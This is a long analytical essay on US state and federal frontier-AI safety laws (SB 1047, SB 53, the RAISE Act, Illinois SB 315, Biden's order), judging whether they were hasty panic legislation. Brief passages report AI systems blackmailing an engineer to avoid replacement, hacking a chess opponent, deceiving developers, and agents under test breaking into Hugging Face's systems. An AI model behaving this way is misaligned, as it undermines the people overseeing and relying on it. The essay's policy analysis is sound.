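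Another early fault was that the bill asked developers to decide whether a model could be dangerous before they had trained it. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called this a "catch-22", because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. The Senate committee replied that the Chamber had misread the text, because a developer unable to rule out danger could still train the model if it took precautions. But in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the same complaint, agreed that the provision was confusing, and proposed abolishing the exemption for models that a developer had declared safe in advance. The opponents had found a real defect, though the committee's fix was to apply the duties to every covered model.

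The same committee narrowed the shutdown rule. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had feared having to build in a kill switch or being held responsible for copies they could no longer control. The amended rule exempted modified versions outside the developer's control, and the final bill required developers to shut down only models they controlled.

In August legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and limited penalties to violations that had caused harm or imminently threatened it. Industry had asked for much of what changed. In June the Chamber had complained of harsh penalties, including "potential criminal liability", and in July Anthropic, one of the few companies likely to train a covered model, had requested several of the changes in a letter. Wiener told reporters he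 had not conceded every point the industry raised, and Fortune (2024) quotes him calling the result a "light-touch bill".

The change to "reasonable care" made the bill easier to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls reasonable care the default standard in common law and stresses that nobody would have had to prove a model safe. Removing the division, however, meant that the attorney general would have had to find expertise elsewhere. The division would have reviewed the developers' certifications each year, advised the attorney general on violations, and charged fees to pay for the work.

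### No incident to respond to

Neither committee's analysis names an accident, attack or crime that led to the bill. The closest thing to a trigger was two open letters in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wiener introduced the bill 253 days after the second letter. By comparison, Britain's ban on pit bulls took effect 86 days after the dog attack of May 1991.

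The concern was also older than the letters. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 drawn up by researchers and philosophers, one of which describes the risks of AI as potentially catastrophic or existential. The resolution shows that legislators had come across the idea by then, though passing it carried no risk for them and doesn't show that they had thought hard about it.

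The bill's expanded whistleblower protections may have been a reaction to the news. Current and former OpenAI employees published a letter, which the privacy committee dated to 2 June 2024, complaining that AI companies had "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The committee opened its analysis with that letter sixteen days later, and Wiener promised to expand the bill's protection for whistleblowers. The March text had already barred companies from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general. The final version added an anonymous channel for complaints inside each company, monthly updates for the person who complained, and protection for contractors' employees. The letter probably helped prompt these additions, but they extended an existing clause and addressed the problem the employees had described.

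### The evidence before the committees

The Senate Judiciary Committee's 38-page analysis bases its case for the danger mostly on statements by well-known people. It quotes the pause letter at length and names the most famous signatories of the extinction statement. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. To show that the bill's duties were workable, it notes that seven leading companies had promised the White House similar testing in July 2023, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the US Senate such requirements were "vital".

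Wiener came closest to arguing from data. He wrote that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. He concluded that it was prudent to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations before release. The Center for AI Safety added a statement by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

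This is a decent argument for testing, but it does not establish how likely a critical harm was. Wiener conceded that performance on any individual task is harder to predict than average performance across tasks, and helping someone build a weapon is an individual task. METR had reported that it could no longer rule something out, which is weaker than finding that it would happen.

The Assembly's privacy committee was more willing to discuss likelihood. It thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might be "completely harmless". This was its reason for letting officials adjust the threshold. It also doubted the rule on fine-tuning, which kept the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had added nearly a third as much computing as the bill's threshold for a new model. OpenAI's guidance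 suggested that around 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) of fine-tuning were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. GPT-4 had been trained on about 13 trillion, according to leaked figures that the committee treated with caution. The committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

Neither analysis estimates the cost of compliance or compares the bill with other ways of reducing the same risks. The opponents said the costs would be high but gave no figures either. Their better arguments were about the bill's design. The Chamber's coalition said that a threshold based on size was both too broad and too narrow, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. It predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year, and wanted California to wait for federal standards being prepared by the US AI Safety Institute.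 The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the rules would entrench the largest developers, but praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

Supporters answered that the burden would be light. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* stresses that the bill would affect very few developers, many of which already ran similar tests. This fairly answers the charge of excessive cost, but it also lowers the expected benefit, since the bill would mainly have made existing practice compulsory and stopped companies from dropping it later.

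Kenneth Baker had relied on one unnamed expert for his view of pit bulls. California's legislators could consult named experts, published statements and the other side's objections, and they acted on some of the objections. Their evidence on the probability of harm was still thin. Expert judgement and extrapolation were perhaps the only evidence available about models that nobody had built yet, but the committees mostly printed endorsements when they could have asked the experts for estimates and reasons.

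### The charge of doomsday thinking

The bluntest version of the charge in the legislative record comes from the Chamber of Progress. It said the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about "machines run amok" and other nightmares with "no basis in reality". Weiss-Blatt's version is about the people behind the bill, and the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety did co-sponsor it. (In California a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it.)

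Some of what the committees wrote supports their critics. Both analyses call regulation "especially urgent" because of existential risks. The privacy committee praised the amended bill as a strong framework in the face of possible "human extinction", a phrase it took from the OpenAI employees. This focus on how bad an outcome would be fits the pattern Sunstein describes, although the same committee elsewhere considered how likely the outcome was.

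Fear of extinction is less evident in the bill itself. The word "extinction" does not appear in the legislature's findings, which mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, or in the definition of critical harm. A cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to a power grid would be a familiar kind of disaster. Concern about losing control of AI does appear in the clause on models that commit crimes with little human oversight, and in the duty to report a model that acts without a user's request or "escapes". These clauses partly reflect the concerns of people who fear extinction. The protocols, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections resemble rules for other hazardous industries, and people could support them without fearing extinction.

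Legislators also turned down some requests from the more alarmed side. The Future of Life Institute asked them to delete the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. Deleting it would have extended the bill to much smaller harms. Legislators kept the threshold but accepted the institute's request for mandatory independent audits. No one proposed enacting the six-month pause.

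The Senate committee answered that the charge of fiction stood "in direct contrast" to public statements by industry leaders and leading academics. Wiener made a similar argument after the veto in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked empirical evidence. His office also cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority and 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups.

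The reply refutes the claim that the danger was simply invented, because people who had built these systems believed in it, including executives whose companies the bill would regulate. It is less convincing about the evidence for that danger. The survey measures concern, and an eminent researcher's concern is a reason to investigate a risk but doesn't establish its size. The executives' stated concern is also questionable evidence, since Luccioni and LaCroix suspect the laboratories of spreading alarm to make their products seem powerful. Some of those executives may have sincerely believed in the danger and also welcomed the publicity.

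### Newsom's objections

Governor Newsom agreed with more of the bill's premises than its opponents did. In his veto message, he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be justified. His three main objections correspond roughly to overbreadth, symbolism and thin evidence.

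Newsom first complained that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This charge of overbreadth is weak as he put it. The bill's duties fell on the developer and concerned catastrophic misuse, so a company using a covered model to summarise emails would have had no duties. The developer would still have had to test the model, because the same model might also be able to help with a cyberattack. The EU had run into the same difficulty with general-purpose models in 2021.

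Newsom did not use the bill's strongest example of overbreadth. SB 1047 would have required developers to take care over versions of their models that outsiders had modified, up to a limit that an Assembly committee doubted anyone could manage. This rule would have most burdened companies that publish their models openly, since they cannot supervise what others do with them. Even so, it would have affected only companies that spend $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one.

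Newsom's second objection was that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. A law that addresses only one source of a danger may still reduce that danger, so this objection, though similar to the charge of symbolism, does not establish it. The final bill was more than symbolic, since it had penalties, compulsory audits and enforcement by the attorney general, although the August amendments had weakened the supervision. Newsom's claim about smaller models was plausible, but he named no dangerous small model and cited no study, so it was a conjecture much like those he criticised in the bill.

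Newsom also said that rules must keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention that the bill required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds every year from 2027. He could have objected that the agency had no power to change the $100 million training-cost threshold, so officials would have needed a new law to cover a dangerous small model.

The third objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom did not define the phrase, but it presumably means a study of how fast capabilities are growing and when they are likely to become dangerous. Wiener's argument about computing power was a short version of such a study, and the think tank report that the Senate committee quoted dealt with trends in frontier models. But neither gives a probability or a date for any critical harm, and the legislature had not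 commissioned a study of its own. Newsom was right on this point, and thin evidence is the one mark of panic that the legislative record supports reasonably well. He then asked a group of experts to provide the missing analysis, and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53.

Wiener thought it was contradictory to object that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the risks are urgent but the state must be cautious. The first two objections are consistent, because a law that relies on a poor proxy can cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. The Dangerous Dogs Act did this by using breed as a proxy for danger, and the Chamber of Commerce had made the same criticism of SB 1047 in April. Compute is a better proxy than breed in one respect, because everyone agrees that capability tends to rise with it.

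The second pair can also be reconciled. Someone may want to act before a catastrophe and still ask for a forecast first, since a forecast can be made before anyone is harmed. But the remedy Newsom suggested, rules based on where a system is deployed, would not catch a small, specialised model that a criminal runs in private, which is the case he used to show that the bill's coverage was too narrow. Extending the bill to small models would have placed its burdens on many more developers, including the start-ups whose innovation he wanted to protect. His criticisms are compatible as descriptions of the bill's faults, but no single alternative he mentioned would have met them all.

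### Lobbying as a rival explanation

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry. Several facts fit her explanation. Nine organisations had registered their opposition by the April hearing and nineteen by June, including associations of fuel retailers and land title companies, whose members were unlikely ever to train a frontier model. Newsom began his reasons for the veto by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His arguments also closely resemble the Chamber of Commerce's. The Chamber had argued in its letters that size is a bad measure of risk, that the state should regulate high-risk applications rather than the technology, and that federal bodies were already working on standards, and all three points reappear in some form in the veto message.

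None of this proves that lobbying caused the veto, because Newsom could have found the arguments persuasive regardless of who made them. He also reported signing more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous thirty days, on "specific, known risks", so he was not opposed to all regulation of the industry. But those bills may have mattered less to the largest developers.

Lobbying explains the bill's origins at least as well as it explains the veto. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, one of them founded to campaign on catastrophic risk, and a sympathetic senator took it up. Wiener's office said that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming public support, but people who approve of a bill when a pollster describes it have not necessarily demanded it. The press ran no campaign comparable to the one against pit bulls in 1991. Opposition in the Senate also grew, from one vote against the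 bill in May to nine in August, whereas in a panic one would expect opponents to keep quiet. Even if fear convinced the bill's backers, a small group persuading a legislature over seven months looks more like ordinary interest-group politics than panic.

### The veto as a check

No British official could have vetoed the Dangerous Dogs Bill as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. California's governor is elected separately from the legislature and must explain a veto to it in writing.

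The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. It had 60 days, not counting joint recesses, to reconsider the bill, according to the notices in California State Assembly's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). An override required 27 votes in the Senate, according to California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), and 54 in the Assembly. The final text of SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate, which would have been enough, and 48 in the Assembly, six too few. The bill's history ends with the veto still awaiting consideration.

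The veto worked as a check in that someone outside the legislature examined the bill and asked for better evidence. But it was a crude check, because Newsom could only sign or reject the whole bill. He could not send back the rule on modified models and keep the audits. Wiener complained that the governor's office had offered none of its criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. A veto can also stop a careful law as easily as a hasty one. SB 1047 had gone through seven months of hearings and amendments, and its worst drafting faults were gone before it reached Newsom.

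## The state frontier-model laws passed after the veto

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Scott Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. New York enacted a similar law that December, and Illinois did so in July 2026. Two months later, California added two laws on the auditors who check AI companies' work. Because Newsom's experts reported between the veto and the new law, SB 53 is a fair test of whether waiting for evidence produces a better statute. The new laws are narrower than SB 1047, but they may not do much, because they mostly require companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risks and let them decide how to do it.

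### The report Newsom commissioned

Newsom gave the task to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They and twenty colleagues published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and issued the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill and set out eight principles, half of them about getting more information from AI companies.

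For the state of the science, they relied on an international report by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. It divides AI risks into two groups: those with well-established evidence of harm, such as scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and breaches of privacy, and those with "unclear but growing" evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 1047 had dealt almost entirely with the second group, so Newsom's complaint about the evidence for the bill was fair.

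Bommasani and colleagues then described what had changed since the veto, mostly from the companies' own test results. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found one of its models strong enough at cyberattacks to trigger an early warning. These results are better evidence than the endorsements the committees had printed in 2024, because they record what particular models did in tests. But the tests measured capability under artificial conditions, and the companies that ran them had commercial reasons to make their products look powerful or safe. Bommasani and colleagues also say that none of their examples of deceptive behaviour by models is likely to show an immediate risk.

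Newsom got about half of the "trajectory analysis" he had wanted. The report shows that AI capabilities had risen quickly in nine months, but it gives no probability for any catastrophe. It also acknowledges that experts disagree about whether progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that there is some evidence for each view.

It responds to this uncertainty by proposing what it calls evidence-generating policy. If nobody outside the companies knows how large a risk is, a government can first make the companies disclose what they know and decide on stricter rules later. This is a good reply to the objection that the evidence is thin, because a duty to publish needs much less justification than a ban. The information was missing. An index of 14 leading developers, based on reports they submitted, gave them an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness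 about their models' effects after release.

The report also argues from historical cases. Tobacco and oil companies knew their products were harmful and hid this from the public. Seat belts were required in new American cars from 1968, but a 1984 poll still found 65% of Americans opposed to laws on wearing them. The other cases concern the internet, pesticides and building codes. Some commenters on the draft objected that the cases mostly showed policy succeeding. A law passed in alarm, such as the Dangerous Dogs Act, would have been a useful addition.

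### The recommendations and the law

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. But Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report appeared, and revised it afterwards. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, has the final wording of most of the provisions below.

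| Subject | The report's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks | Look at the danger that AI adds to existing technology such as search engines | Ignores harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere |
| Safety practices | Companies should publish their risks, precautions and tests | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Outside assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers who test models | Large developers disclose how far they use outside assessors, but need not use any; no protection for researchers |
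| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors, and warnings about dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks, including when they warn of lawful dangers; contractors have no protection |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, narrowly defined at first | The same |
| Who must comply | Do not rely on compute alone; avoid general measures of company size | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
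| Updating | Officials should be able to change both the numbers and the measures | A state department recommends changes every year, and the legislature decides |

SB 53 and the report agree on most of the subjects to cover but differ on how much the state should demand. They differ most on outside assessment. Bommasani and colleagues, who summed up their approach as "trust but verify", thought disclosure was often insufficient without someone to verify it, but the law provides for little verification.

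The report also advised against the revenue test because it would miss small companies that build influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had recently done. Under SB 53, such a company must provide only basic information about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Legislators acknowledged this gap in the Act's findings, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The report also warned that a size test could catch large firms in other industries that merely experiment with AI, but SB 53 avoids this problem by also applying a compute threshold.

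The incident-reporting rules may follow the report's advice too closely. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself within 72 hours. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer outside a test in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, which must be reported even if nobody is hurt. The report recommended a narrow definition so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial cases. But it also cited early detection of dangers as a benefit of incident reporting, and officials would want to know about a stolen model even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

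### How SB 53 shrank

SB 53 became law 265 days after its introduction. The dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* show a fairly even pace. The Senate passed the bill on 28 May and the Assembly passed it on 12 September. The last week was less orderly. The final amendments are dated 5 September, the privacy committee held its hearing on the 11th, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's version on the 13th. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions.

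Nearly all the late changes weakened the bill, so the rush did not make it too broad. The committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered. One change since an earlier version made the bill stricter. A catastrophic risk is now one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100, or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

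The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. The final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. As with SB 1047, opposition grew while the text became milder.

The committee's account of the danger cites more experiments than the 2024 accounts did, though it also retells *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which is not evidence. It describes an MIT class in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, and ways to make them, within an hour. It also mentions a model that tried to cheat at chess by hacking its opponent, and another that indicated it would blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

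The experiments support concern, but not all of them support the bill. Finding instructions for making a virus is much easier than making one. In the committee's chemical weapons example, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 candidate poisons in six hours. That was a specialised system built in 2022, when no model had come near 10^26 operations, so SB 53 would not have covered it. The example supports Newsom's point about small models more than Wiener's about large ones. The committee said that experts disagree considerably about rogue or deceptive AI, partly because there is little evidence. This is more candid than the record of SB 1047, though there is still no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

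### New York amends its law before it starts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, which said that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she would sign only if legislators agreed to amend it. They introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and she signed them on 27 March.

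New York's original bill covered developers based on their spending on computing. The final text uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to the National Law Review, and has lower penalties. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents. Unlike California, New York gives a new office in its financial regulator the power to write detailed rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

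In her memorandum, Hochul officially admitted that the legislature had passed a vague bill, and vagueness is a defect whether or not companies complain about it. The lower penalties and the new threshold are harder to describe as corrections, since they mainly bring New York into line with California's more lenient law. The amendments are also closer to a last round of drafting, done in an odd order, than to a later repair, because the governor and the legislature agreed on them before the bill became law and no company ever had to follow the first version. Still, the need for another round after six months on the governor's desk suggests that the legislature had not examined the bill very well.

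### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

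The main novelty of the Illinois law is its audit requirement. From 2028, each large developer must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, and neither California nor New York requires anything similar.

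WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker justified the law by citing the failure of Congress and the president to act. He mentioned no accident. The legislature took the bill's structure from California and New York, which saved work but also meant relying on those states' judgement of the evidence. Copying a good law is reasonable, and Illinois improved on California's disclosure duties by adding the means to check them. Ontario, by contrast, had copied only part of Winnipeg's dog rules.

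### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates licensed "independent verification organisations" that can assess the models of developers who volunteer. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards of independence and integrity. Both laws regulate those who do the checking but, unlike Illinois's, neither requires developers to be checked.

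McNerney's office said that SB 813 "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of Newsom's experts, which is partly true. Bommasani and colleagues did call for third-party evaluation, but they meant a looser arrangement in which thousands of independent researchers test models without a contract with the developer or fear of a lawsuit. They classed contractors separately, as second parties. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays is somewhere between a second and a third party, regardless of the rules on conflicts of interest. Neither SB 813 nor the Illinois law does much for independent researchers who find faults.

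These bills came before governors in the same summer that AI agents being tested by their developers broke into other organisations' computer systems, so the order of events matters. The best-known case, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, began on 11 July and became public on 16 July. Both houses in Illinois had passed the state's bill by 27 May, by 52 to 5 and 110 to 0 according to anintent, a blog citing NBC News, and Governor Pritzker signed it before the attack. Annual audits had been proposed by June 2025, when the California report mentioned bills in Illinois and New York that would have required them.

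McNerney's bill dates from 21 February 2025. FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* shows that the bill's title already mentioned independent verification organisations when the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January 2026. Newsom signed it after the incidents, and they may have made his decision easier. But they cannot explain the central provision, which had been in the bill for at least five months.

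### The laws by the five marks

| Mark | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | 265 days from introduction to signature, with a rushed last week | Six months from passage to signature | Enacted before the July 2026 incidents | SB 813 took 565 days from introduction to signature |
| Thin evidence | An expert report and experiments, but no estimate of likelihood | Final text largely follows California's | Follows California and New York | The expert report's case for outside checks |
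| Overbreadth | Little; the main duties fall on a few rich companies | Broad and vague at first, narrow after amendment | Little | Little; no developer has to take part |
| Symbolism | A real concern: developers set their own standards and penalties are low | Less of one, if the new office writes strict rules | Less of one, because of the audits | Depends on how many developers volunteer |
| Later repair | Yearly review planned from 2027 | Amended before taking effect, partly for vagueness | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

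The laws are narrow by design, and bargaining also narrowed California's. SB 53 covers neither ordinary software nor most AI companies, and the privacy committee called its approach "very light-touch". Fisher Phillips notes that the RAISE Act, unlike most state AI laws, is confined to catastrophic harm. A company can tell whether a law applies to it because it knows its own revenue and can estimate its computing. The laws may well be too narrow, but that would be unusual for laws passed in a panic. Frightened legislators might also be expected to resist the cuts of September 2025, but legislators made them in a week.

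Breadth explains the replacement of Colorado's AI Act better than fear does. The Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed with reservations in May 2024, required both developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring, to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Ropes & Gray (2026) attribute the change to scrutiny of the law's sweep by both the federal government and Polis himself, and report that the new text drops the duty of care. The new law relies mainly on disclosure and consumers' rights, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) it starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*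 describes several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and companies worried about costs, so lobbying played a large part and the new law is at most partly a repair of the old one. Bias is a well-established harm of AI, unlike the loss of control that concerns the frontier laws, yet legislators replaced the law on bias, so good evidence of a harm does not help a law much if it covers more businesses than the state is willing to burden.

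### Whether disclosure is only symbolic

Bommasani and colleagues discuss the suspicion that rules of this kind are "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. Critics can point to several features of SB 53. According to the committee, it prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related information. The largest fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million. According to the Act, the major developers were also already voluntarily publishing frameworks for managing these risks.

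SB 53 is more than symbolic because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. They could previously break these promises without penalty, but the attorney general can now enforce them. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. Outsiders would otherwise have no way to learn about these risks.

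A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write modest ones. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois's audits don't solve the problem, because an auditor who checks a company against a vague commitment will probably find that the company has kept it. New York's office could do more if it used its rulemaking power to specify what a framework must contain.

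In response to the charge of transparency washing, the report argues that publication lets journalists, researchers and campaigners hold companies to account, and that a government should plan in advance how to use the information. The first point is plausible for a handful of famous companies with many critics. California has made a start on the second. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on who the law should cover. But a low number of incidents will be hard to interpret. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that few people comply even with compulsory reporting, and SB 53's definition excludes most near misses.

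SB 53 demands little, as its critics say, but they are wrong to call it empty. Whether it reduces any risk depends on what the legislature does with the reports it requires. If the reports never lead to a stricter rule, or to a decision that none is needed, the critics will turn out to be right that the law is empty.

### What the developers' support shows

Some of the companies that the laws regulate supported them, while associations with much wider memberships opposed them. In California, Anthropic supported SB 53, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it to the end, and three other business associations wanted further amendments. According to the aggregator Particle News, Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, while trade groups objected to its liability rules, its standards for auditors and its effects on open-source work.

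Of the two sceptical explanations for this support, the weaker is that large companies welcome rules that keep small competitors out, as Luccioni and LaCroix suspect of licences and compute thresholds. A start-up that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53, and one above that threshold but below $500 million in revenue has few. If anything, the revenue test puts the large companies at a disadvantage.

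The other explanation is that companies support laws that require what they already do. This is much more convincing for SB 53, since Anthropic published a framework before any state required one. Such a company also benefits because less open rivals must now publish too, and because a moderate law may forestall a stricter one.

Illinois is a harder case for the sceptic because its law requires annual audits, which were not simply existing practice and which California had removed from SB 53 in response to the bill's opponents. Two leading developers accepted them within a year. Perhaps they thought compulsory audits were inevitable and preferred a version they found tolerable. They may also have wanted the large states to settle on one set of rules. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The three states' laws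 share a revenue threshold, though *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "emerging patchwork". The audits do not begin until 2028, so the companies have endorsed a requirement they have not yet had to meet.

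## Executive orders on AI from Biden to Trump

An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote, officials can write one in weeks, and the next president can revoke it in a day. Many orders end when a new president takes office. Haste and later reversal are therefore weaker signs of panic in an order than in a statute. The evidence behind an order, its breadth and its practical effect are more informative. A president can use only the powers that the Constitution and existing statutes provide, so an order usually consists mostly of tasks for officials and binds companies only where an existing law allows it.

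### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared and five months after the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. His staff deliberately worked fast. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), quotes his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalling what the president told him: "We can't move at a normal government pace."

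Some of the order's groundwork predated the alarm over AI. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with privacy and algorithmic discrimination, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The order builds on that document and on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It also followed the safety-testing promises that leading companies made to Biden in July 2023. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), 15 companies had made such commitments by the end of 2023.

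The order turned some of those promises into duties. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the full text, told the Commerce Department to demand reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. Until the department set its own criteria, it had to require reports on:

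- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would take about twelve days to reach 10^26.

Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, they had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy itself. These provisions did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly on the tests.

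The order's general reporting threshold is hard to call overbroad, because it covered so little. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by 30 December 2024, three weeks before the order ended. About 20 models had crossed the EU's lower threshold. Companies still had to report their plans for larger models, and the count does not cover the order's biological threshold.

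Pistillo and Villalobos were more worried that dangerous models would escape the rule. The order did not make clear whether the operations used in fine-tuning counted towards the total. A developer could also train a new model using an existing one, which they estimated might save up to nine-tenths of the computing. Or the developer could let a finished model use far more computing on each answer, which raises performance without adding to the training total. They proposed counting such techniques, which would have made the rule more accurate but harder to apply.

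### Mostly work for officials

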